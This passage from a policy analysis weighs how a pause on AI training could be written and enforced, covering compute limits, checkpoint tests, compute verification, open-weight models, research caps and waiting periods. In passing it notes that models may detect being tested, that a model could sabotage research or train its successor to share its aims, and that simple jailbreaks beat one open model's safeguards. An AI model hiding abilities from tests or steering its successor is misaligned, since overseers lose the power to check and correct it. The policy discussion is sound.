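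Nuclear power is a closer match for a pause, because a company needs permission before it builds a reactor. Engineers can calculate from the design how the core will behave if a pump or a valve fails, and use the results to estimate how often a serious accident will happen. American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. An AI developer has no comparable way to calculate a planned model's behavior from its code and data. It could submit a document with the same headings as a reactor application, but its estimate of the risk of a serious accident, the most important number in the document, would be a guess.

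The comparison with reactors does support inspection once work has begun. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant, and American slaughterhouses may operate only when a government inspector is present. MIRI cites both as precedents for inspectors in data centres.

### Checks during the run

Training produces evidence that the authority did not have when it approved the run. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can demand these checkpoints and can pause a run or a whole class of runs if it sees worrying abilities or behavior.

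Running these tests later in training makes them more informative but less safe. By the scaling law described earlier, with α = 0.05, the part of the loss above the floor is only about 3.5% higher halfway through the planned compute than at the end. A test at that point should reveal most of what pretraining will produce, but by then a model almost as capable as the final one already exists. After 1% of the compute, the same part of the loss is still about 26% higher than at the end, so a test then reveals less about the final model. No test of a pretraining checkpoint shows what later reinforcement learning will add.

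An agency could use the checkpoints to approve a run in stages, allowing the first tenth of the compute and then deciding on the rest. This is less demanding than requiring a guarantee in advance, and it gives the agency a real decision. It works only if tests reveal dangerous abilities before they can do harm, and tests may miss those abilities if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Stopping a run is technically easy, since the operator only has to switch off the job. The order to stop should also state what happens to the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. A developer that keeps them can resume within hours, and a thief can steal them as easily as checkpoints from a finished run.

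### Appeals

MIRI's draft gives a developer no way to appeal a refusal, because only governments can use its dispute procedure. The developer's government could raise a concern, and the other side would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify its position. If that failed, the case would go to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. A country that refused a run could therefore prevent the Council from reversing the refusal, even if it had refused the run to hold back a rival's company.

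National law can offer developers more protection. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a training run, so that officials cannot make what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic's June framework also includes safeguards against misuse of the blocking power. A pause law could require written reasons for a refusal and let a court review them. The refusal would have to stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise the developer could train the model before the court ruled.

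### How many applications there would be

The number of applications depends on where the law sets its compute limit and on whether it covers experiments and changes to existing models. No official count exists, so the table uses simple assumptions.

Kumar and Manning's medians imply that about 40 models released in 2027 would exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The table assumes that developers apply twice for every model they release, because some projects fail, and that each application takes six reviewers three months.

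An estimate of how many training runs would need approval under a limit of one billion parameters can start with the number of people who work with models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had about 8 million users in April 2025. The table assumes that one user in 1,000 trains a new model above the limit each year, that one in 20 fine-tunes an existing one, and that 20 companies each do 500 experiments above the limit. A quick review takes one person a week, and a reviewer works 46 weeks a year.

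| What needs approval | Applications a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs above 10^25 FLOP | 80 | 120 |
| New models above 1 billion parameters, by individual users | 8,000 | 170 |
| Companies' experiments above 1 billion parameters | 10,000 | 220 |
| Fine-tuning models above 1 billion parameters | 400,000 | 8,700 |

The shares of users are guesses, and the results change in proportion to them, but the difference between 80 applications and several thousand is too large for even considerable errors to erase. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, specialists could study each run closely, whereas with a limit of one billion parameters, reviewers would spend their time on applications from students and small firms. If the parameter limit also covered fine-tuning, the agency would need more people than the roughly 5,000 researchers that MIRI estimates work at the leading AI companies.

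The cost would also be out of proportion to the risk. If a reviewer costs $3,000 a week, a one-week review of the student's billion-parameter run described earlier would cost 25 times as much as the $120 of computing. An agency could avoid most of this cost by licensing a laboratory once for all its small runs, or by asking only for a declaration. Either change would turn PauseAI's lower level into something close to a reporting duty.

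### Staff and delay

The law has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. The Center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the Center did not finish in time, so the requirement would be only as strong as the Center's staff and tools allowed. A pause needs the opposite default, with no training until the agency has answered. Under that default, a government that wanted to stop AI development could do so by cutting the agency's budget, without refusing any applications.

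Reviews also have to be fast enough to keep up with the technology. According to Amodei, a medicine typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of 280,000 in seven years. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the developer applied would take about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP when the agency decided, only three times as much as the student's run. Even during a more realistic three-month review, the compute needed would fall by about 36%, so developers would often want to revise their plans before getting an answer.

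The agency would have to recruit reviewers from the companies it regulates, since few other people have trained large models. Some proposals would reduce the government's workload by using private evaluators. Amodei would accept evaluation by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The same might be true of an approval regime with a compute limit near the frontier, but not of one with thousands of applicants.

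### Trade secrets

An application would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, and under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would inspect the code and data of each other's companies. They would view the data under supervision, either on site or through a secure system that logs their access, and could not take storage devices out of the building.

These rules protect files better than ideas, because an inspector can remember a training method that takes two sentences to explain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

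The whitelist makes the problem worse because companies already use methods they have never published. If the technical body adds these methods to the list, it reveals them to competitors, and if it leaves them off, their owners have to stop using them. An authority could approve a secret method for one company alone, but that would give the company a legal advantage over everyone else.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

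When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that by December Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

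The charge that approval favours established companies has a sound economic basis. Suppose an application costs $2 million in lawyers, engineers' time and security audits, whatever the size of the run. That would add 29% to Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only 0.3% to the cost of a run 100 times as large. A company that already sells a successful model also has income to support it while it waits for approval, which a newcomer with no product lacks.

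The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, as Anthropic's framework does through its revenue and research tests. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Under a pause, the exemptions would also be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 showed that a strong model can be cheap to train, and a developer's low revenue would not make a harmful model any less harmful. A pause law therefore has to cover small developers and cannot answer this objection by exempting them, as current laws do.

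The government could also answer the criticism that licensing favors large companies by paying small applicants' costs and publishing its reasons for each decision, so that outsiders can see whether large companies get better treatment. The criticism is weaker against a flat ban, which stops the leading companies from training their next models too and leaves no official for them to lobby case by case. They would still keep the advantage of their existing models.

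### Checking the declared compute

An approval regime depends on developers staying within the compute they declared. To check this, an authority would start with a register of chips. MIRI's draft requires each country to list the location, type and number of the chips in every large cluster, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

Inspectors can use the register and the operating records to calculate the most computation that a cluster could have done. Suppose a developer has permission for 10^24 FLOP and declares 1,000 H100s for 12 days, but the records show that the chips were busy for 40 days. At the speed MIRI assumes, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The developer would then have to show what else the chips were doing. To check the answer, inspectors could repeat the declared training between two checkpoints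 and see whether they got the same result. The table lists other methods and how *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates their readiness.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now, but misses private data centres |
| Software that classifies chip activity | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
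| Electricity monitoring | Whether a site has a large, steady load | Usable now for rough detection |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Needs some engineering |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |

None of these methods is enough by itself. A customer can divide a training run among several cloud companies, so someone has to combine the companies' records. Monitoring electricity use does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and nobody has published figures on how often it would raise a false alarm.

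The classifying software identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but most of its flags could still be wrong where AI training is rare. If 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs were AI training and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50, so only about one flag in six would be right. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against developers who deliberately disguise their training.

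These methods may be good enough for a national agency that regulates companies with assets to lose. A treaty between rival governments needs stronger proof, and the methods that could provide it are the least developed. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China on AI to prepare ways to verify an agreement, and that national AI institutes build the technical skills for it. Until better methods exist, MIRI's draft relies on inspectors and cameras inside data centres. It also allows the technical body to restrict the network connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.

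## Dealing with capable models that already exist

A ban on training new models does not affect models that already exist. A company can withdraw a closed model by switching it off, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Whoever drafts the ban therefore has to decide whether people may keep using existing models, and whether they may train them further.

### How far existing models exceed the proposed limits

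Anyone can already download models trained with more compute than MIRI would allow. MIRI would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. It puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, at about 5 × 10^24.

Running such a model takes little hardware. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 of these chips without monitoring.

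Anyone can now download models far above the limits that PauseAI chose to match GPT-4. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while PauseAI's limit is one trillion. Because it has 104 billion active parameters, it would also exceed the compute limit of 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used nearly that many for the much smaller Kimi K2.

The difference in ability is just as large. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best closed models had reached 169 by October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the closed ones in the first months of 2026. If that gap still held in October, the best open-weight model was about 35 points above GPT-4.

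Under PauseAI's rule, a company could therefore legally download a much better model than any it could legally train. Few companies would train general models from scratch. Most development would consist of modifying existing models, so the rules on modification would matter more than the limit on new training.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

If a pause exempts existing models, the public keeps every model that can be downloaded when the pause begins. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level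 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

Measured this way, the gap grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cybersecurity in October. The comparison uses a special version of Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most test whether a model can build an exploit, a way to attack a computer through a flaw in its software. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best open-weight score at 160. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

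Epoch AI made its comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were public, so it doesn't establish that open-weight models are especially weak at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed model from June on three of those networks, which suggests a gap of about five months.

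The true gaps may be longer. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on nine benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on eight with private questions. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. An exemption for "existing models" would cover those unreleased models too, unless the drafter limited it to models already in public use.

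### Four ways to treat existing models

| Rule | What people could still do | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt existing models completely | Use them and train them further without limit | Companies with the best models and the most chips |
| Exempt them but limit further training | Use them and make small changes | Companies that have already finished their post-training |
| Restrict hosting or deployment | Run private copies that inspectors can't find | People with their own chips, including those who ignore the law |
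| Freeze each developer at its current level | Use existing models and replace them with equally good ones | The company in the lead |

The main argument for an exemption is that people already depend on these models. Barnett expects the economy, the military and daily life to rely on AI more and more, and argues that letting people keep using existing systems would make a halt less costly and easier to defend politically. Exempting these systems means assuming that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful model, or if someone could modify it to do so.

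Completely exempting existing models would undo much of the ban, because a company could continue pretraining an old model with as much compute as it liked. The exemption would also encourage developers to finish as many large runs as possible before the ban took effect. The law would have to state whether an unfinished model qualifies, since a developer could otherwise present an early checkpoint as an existing model and resume the run.

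### Limiting further training

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* exempts existing models but limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP. It counts any training of an older model as post-training. Otherwise, a developer might describe continued pretraining as a new run and claim the limit for new models, which is ten times as high.

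Existing models need a separate training allowance that counts only compute used after the ban begins. If regulators instead added up all of a model's training, as the European Commission does, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would make even an hour of fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 illegal, because the model already exceeds that limit.

An allowance of 10^23 FLOP would hardly restrict a company adapting Kimi K2 to its own documents, because it is enough to train the model on about 510 billion additional tokens. But it would have prevented DeepSeek-R1, whose post-training took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the model's total compute and eight times the allowance. Smaller improvements would remain possible. The school mathematics experiment described earlier used about 2% of its model's original training compute, which for Kimi K2 would be 6 × 10^22 FLOP, within the allowance.

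The limit also has a loophole, because in If Anyone Builds It's version of the treaty (*Article IV*) it applies to each post-training run separately, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. A company could therefore train a model a hundred times, just below 10^22 FLOP each time, and use almost 10^24 FLOP in total. The obvious remedy is to count all training since the treaty began, which would be practical for a closed model with one owner. But with an open-weight model, one group may start from a version that another group has already modified, so inspectors would have to trace the model's whole history.

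Secret violations would be much easier than under the ban on new models. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would take 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, compared with two years for 10^24.

People could also improve a model's performance without training it, for example by writing better prompts. MIRI's restrictions on training methods don't cover methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, so they slow the improvement of existing models but don't stop it.

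This option favours companies whose models have already had extensive post-training. Someone who has downloaded a pretrained model without post-training might not be allowed to turn it into a good assistant or agent, while OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their own.

### Restricting hosting and deployment

The PauseAI text of October 2024 requires tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment and does not exempt models already in use. Read literally, it could require companies to withdraw models that millions of people rely on.

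GLM-5.3 would probably fail such a test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete cyberattacks without human help. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have found similar problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

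A government could order cloud companies to stop offering GLM-5.3, or to filter and log requests to it. This would stop some careless or impulsive misuse. A determined attacker would download the model and run it privately, so the order would mostly affect businesses and researchers who obey the law. It would also help companies that sell closed models by removing a cheaper competitor. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

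To reach private copies, inspectors would have to monitor very small groups of chips. The 16 H100s that MIRI leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for two copies of Kimi K2 at 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 is slightly too large, at about 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision, but a good future model half its size would fit.

Restrictions are more practical for existing models that are still closed. Only a few companies hold their parameters, and a law could forbid publishing them and require strong protection against theft. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a model from spreading if only a limited group has received it, although they could hardly verify that nobody had made further copies. A law could therefore exempt the use of all existing models while prohibiting the release of any more parameters.

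### Freezing each developer at its current level

A government could instead forbid each developer from training a model better than its own current best. On the index Raschka used, Anthropic would be limited to 368 and Moonshot to 337. Amazon might be limited to 323, the score of its open-weight model Ergo. A new company has no model, so a literal version of the rule would never let it train one.

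Anthropic would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted, and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that kept its companies behind American ones. A limit on training compute also tends to preserve the current ranking, but less strictly, because a company that is behind can download a better open-weight model and build on it, or look for more efficient ways to train below the limit.

The rule could let every developer catch up with the leader but go no further. This would be fairer, but large training runs would continue, and an agency would have to forecast whether each one might produce a model above the leader's level. If Moonshot caught up and published its model's parameters as usual, anyone could download a model as good as the best closed one.

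Governments could also order companies to delete their strongest closed models. That would set the frontier back only to the best open-weight model, which Raschka estimates is about three months behind. It would also be hard to prove that a company had complied. Barnett points out that training normally leaves copies of the model on many chips, and that a developer might extract another copy even from secure hardware.

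### Whether a pause is pointless because capable models are everywhere

Critics can argue that it is too late to pause AI because anyone can already download a powerful model. Uren (2026) makes a similar point about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writing that "the genie is out of the bottle" and that organisations have to prepare for attackers who use AI.

Uren is largely right about preventing misuse of abilities that open-weight models already have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 received security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. A ban on training new models would not take GLM-5.3 away from anyone. Only better defences, or very intrusive monitoring of small computers, could reduce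 that danger.

Even for misuse, though, the argument applies only to what open-weight models can do now. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. A pause could keep abilities at that level out of public hands, as long as companies did not release the models and no one stole them.

Extra time is valuable to defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Models with similar abilities became freely available about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a pause had prevented their release, defenders would have had longer to fix the vulnerabilities.

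The availability of capable models is a much weaker argument against a pause that aims to prevent far stronger systems. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and nobody can download one. The fact that people can download Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a reason to allow the training of a superintelligence. MIRI can therefore consistently propose exempting every existing model while banning new training at a level that many of them exceed.

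A related objection is that rival countries could catch up during a pause. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Raschka's figures suggest it could now take about three months. This is a strong argument against a long national pause, and it is why MIRI wants a global one.

### Existing models can help build their successors

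The argument from released models is stronger if those models can do AI research. People could then use them to build the more capable systems that a pause is supposed to prevent, without training anything above the limit.

Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a Claude model released at the start of September, at least on the general index that Raschka used.

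People who download an open-weight model can't necessarily use it to automate a research laboratory. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing research and analysing data. Mantell and Stewart report that none of the models could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but fell short at designing informative experiments. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

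Existing models could shorten a pause even if they only partly help with research. If research cuts the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, MIRI's limit would hold back an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today for about 2.6 years. If existing models doubled the speed of research, the delay would fall to 1.3 years. These figures are only illustrative, because recent estimates of progress may already include some help from AI, and researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

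MIRI's ban on research into better training methods is meant to prevent this, but its exemption for existing models makes the ban harder to enforce. Inspectors in a data centre would first check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would be legal. To find forbidden research, they would also have to know what users were asking the model to do.

Barnett concludes that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to monitor its use, either by detecting forbidden work or by checking that chips run only approved models. A pause law could include such monitoring as a fallback, triggered by tests of existing models. But it would be feasible only while the model remained closed. If open-weight models stay about three months behind closed ones, monitoring would remain feasible for roughly that long after the first such model came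 on the market, unless the pause had already stopped other developers from catching up.

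## Choosing between a strict rule and one that can be adopted

A stricter rule would fix most of the problems described so far. But it would usually cover more people and give inspectors more to check, so it would be harder to pass.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which many companies and universities could afford. A run at 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. A ban at that level would affect only a few rich companies, and inspectors could look for clusters of 10,000 chips instead of 100. It would also have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, and legislators might accept it because it would stop so little.

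Low limits are also easier to ridicule. An opponent of PauseAI's illustrative limit of one billion parameters can point to the student with $120, and even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was enough for Sacks to warn about most of Silicon Valley.

A rule can therefore be strict in how much it stops or in how many people it affects. Lowering a size limit increases both. Several proposals from 2026 use triggers other than size, and some of them would slow the leading companies considerably while affecting almost no one else.

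### Revenue and research spending

New York's RAISE Act applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Officials can check revenue from a company's accounts, but this threshold would miss a company that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

Research spending is a better trigger. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California in December 2026, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. A well-funded start-up with no customers would meet that test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but see a gap in the definition. Only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could avoid the law by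 moving its research to smaller models.

### Reserving compute for customers or safety

A government could also regulate how a company divides its chips between uses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that frontier companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring them to use 100% to serve customers would amount to a pause, but the companies would keep earning money.

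A rule requiring companies to spend a share of their compute on safety research can be written without knowing at what size a model becomes dangerous. The difficulty is telling safety research from other research, since much of it is both. The AI Futures Project would address this by making companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, because publication would reveal how those models work. The group suggests setting the share at about 5% at first and raising it once the arrangement works.

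Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of compute used to make models more capable. That share is 64% in their example AI company. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

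A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning expect for AI as a whole. Then 15% of the total will equal the original 64% after

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 1.03 years

After that, the company has as much compute for this research as it had before the cap. The permitted share would have to keep falling to hold the amount of research compute constant.

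Checking the shares means logging every job on every chip. In the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen describe a database that records who ran each job, on what chips, for how long and with what data. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. The summary would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had labelled as unrelated to capability. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

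Companies could also cheat through outsiders. A frontier company might pay another firm to generate training data, and that firm could count the work as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data produced in their customers' sessions.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Much of the recent concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to make future models more capable. The period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, which according to Parekh still lets staff use the new model for safety and security work.

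A waiting period affects very few companies, and customers need not lose anything. Nobody has to decide whether the model is safe. However, it gains little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
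|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up. The effect is small because, during the wait, researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. This explanation is easier to accept than the exact figures.

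A longer wait would have a greater effect. The AI Futures Project suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a more exact version for a legal text. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each saved copy of the model. The hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the parameters without revealing them. The company could then use that copy only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, which would start at 10 and might rise to 90. An auditor can easily check the date of a hash, but still has to find out which model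 did which work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that a wait also needs audited reports on compute, because a company could otherwise break it on unmonitored chips.

California's SB 27 combines a wait with a cap on research compute, both starting on 1 April 2027, but leaves blank the length of the wait and the percentage for the cap. The combination makes sense. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow research immediately and a wait to have long-term benefits that a cap lacks.

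But SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues fear that this could make the wait ineffective. Suppose the wait were nine months and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year. A new model just below 10^25 FLOP would then match a nine-month-old model trained with 3.8 × 10^25. At a factor of 20 a year, it would match one trained with 9.5 × 10^25, close to the maximum Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A company could then do its research with a new, exempt model with little loss of capability. Independent checks of the companies' compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

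### How far a permitted model is from a dangerous one

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. A pause could work the same way. Its designers would estimate how long a skilled team would need to turn the best permitted model into a dangerous one, and keep that time longer than it would take inspectors to find the team and governments to act.

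Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP in total to train, and the team can continue training a permitted model that has already used 5 × 10^25. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 hidden H100s would finish the training in about 59 days, and 1,000 would take 1.6 years. If the best permitted model had used only 10^25 FLOP, the 1,000 chips would take 2.9 years.

Regulators could gain time either by permitting only weaker models or by reducing the number of chips anyone can hold without monitoring. Having both options is useful if someone publishes a strong open-weight model, which nobody can recall, because governments can still lower the limit on chips.

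Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so the estimate of how long a team would need to build one could be badly wrong. Stronger models also speed up research, which shortens the last stage of development most. A drafter who wants the rule to give one year of warning might therefore have to aim for three.

A three-year margin could be very strict in practice. Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for an AI that can do AI research as well as the best humans fall in 2027. If they are right, companies are already about a year from such a system, and keeping them three years away would mean taking away most of their chips, deleting their strongest models, or both.

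### The rules compared

The table lists the rules from strictest to mildest. The order is a rough judgement, since a 10^26 limit and a 15% cap restrict different things.

| Rule | Who is covered | What inspectors must check | Who must agree | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: ban above 10^24 FLOP and limits on research | Anyone with more than 16 H100s, and people who study training methods | Chips, code, data and researchers' work | The United States and China, then other states | Hidden small clusters, use of existing models |
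| Three-year distance from a dangerous model | Anyone with a strong model or many chips | Chips, models and the state of research | The United States and China | Teams that progress faster than the forecast |
| PauseAI: approval from about 1 billion parameters, ban above 10^25 FLOP unless safe | Students and small firms as well as frontier companies | Thousands of applications, and all large runs | A worldwide treaty | Secret runs, which can be very small |
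| All compute reserved for customers | Frontier companies | Whether chips are doing any training | One government | Foreign rivals, better ways to run existing models |
| 15% cap on capability research | Frontier companies | Logs of every job | One government | Research by outside firms, or research labelled as safety |
| Ban above 10^26 FLOP | Companies able to spend about $70 million on a run | Clusters of about 10,000 chips | One government, or a treaty | Most models like Claude's 2026 versions |
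| 60- to 90-day wait | Companies with a new frontier model | Which model did which work | One legislature | Research with the previous model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | The company's own records | Anthropic | Every other company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published plans and incident reports | One state | Every training run, since the act stops none |

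A single government can adopt any of the rules that cover only its own frontier companies. The usual objection is that China would then win the AI race. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up, because they would have no new American models to distil or methods to copy. That is much longer than the three-month gap Raschka measured between open-weight and closed models, and the estimate depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying.

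In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' lead in months matters less than its roughly ninefold advantage in compute. As AI takes over more research and other work, a country with more chips can run more AI workers and more experiments. The advantage would survive a slowdown only if American companies kept their chips and export controls held. Parrack's argument therefore suits a wait or a cap on research better than a treaty that limits chips.

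### How overhang builds up

A common objection to any pause is that it merely stores up progress for later. The process has four steps:

1. A rule stops developers from training models beyond some level of ability.
2. They continue to buy chips and discover better methods, but cannot use them to pass that level.
3. The rule ends, because it expires, a government drops it or a company breaks it.
4. Developers put all the stored chips and methods to use at once, and ability jumps.

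The example below shows how much this could matter. It assumes that each year, training compute would otherwise grow fivefold and better methods would make each FLOP six times as useful, for a combined 30-fold increase. The largest model at the start counts as 1.

| Time | No pause | Two-year pause, chips and methods keep improving | Two-year pause, both stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
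| 1 year | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 27,000 | 27,000 | 30 |

Suppose models become dangerous at 300. Without a pause, developers would reach that level after about 1.7 years. With a pause and a full overhang, they would reach it when they finished their first large run after the pause, perhaps 2.25 years from the start, a delay of about seven months. But if models become dangerous at 10,000, developers would reach that level after 2.7 years with or without the pause. Under a full overhang, a pause postpones only the dangers that would have arrived during it or very soon after.

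In the example, developers jump from 1 to about 2,000 in a single run without building the models in between, so researchers lose the chance to find problems in a moderately stronger model before anyone has a much stronger one.

A real overhang would be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips if they had no new models to sell, and many methods can only be proven in large experiments. If chips and methods both stopped improving, the pause would gain its full two years. This is the practical argument for MIRI's restrictions on research, though they are hard to enforce.

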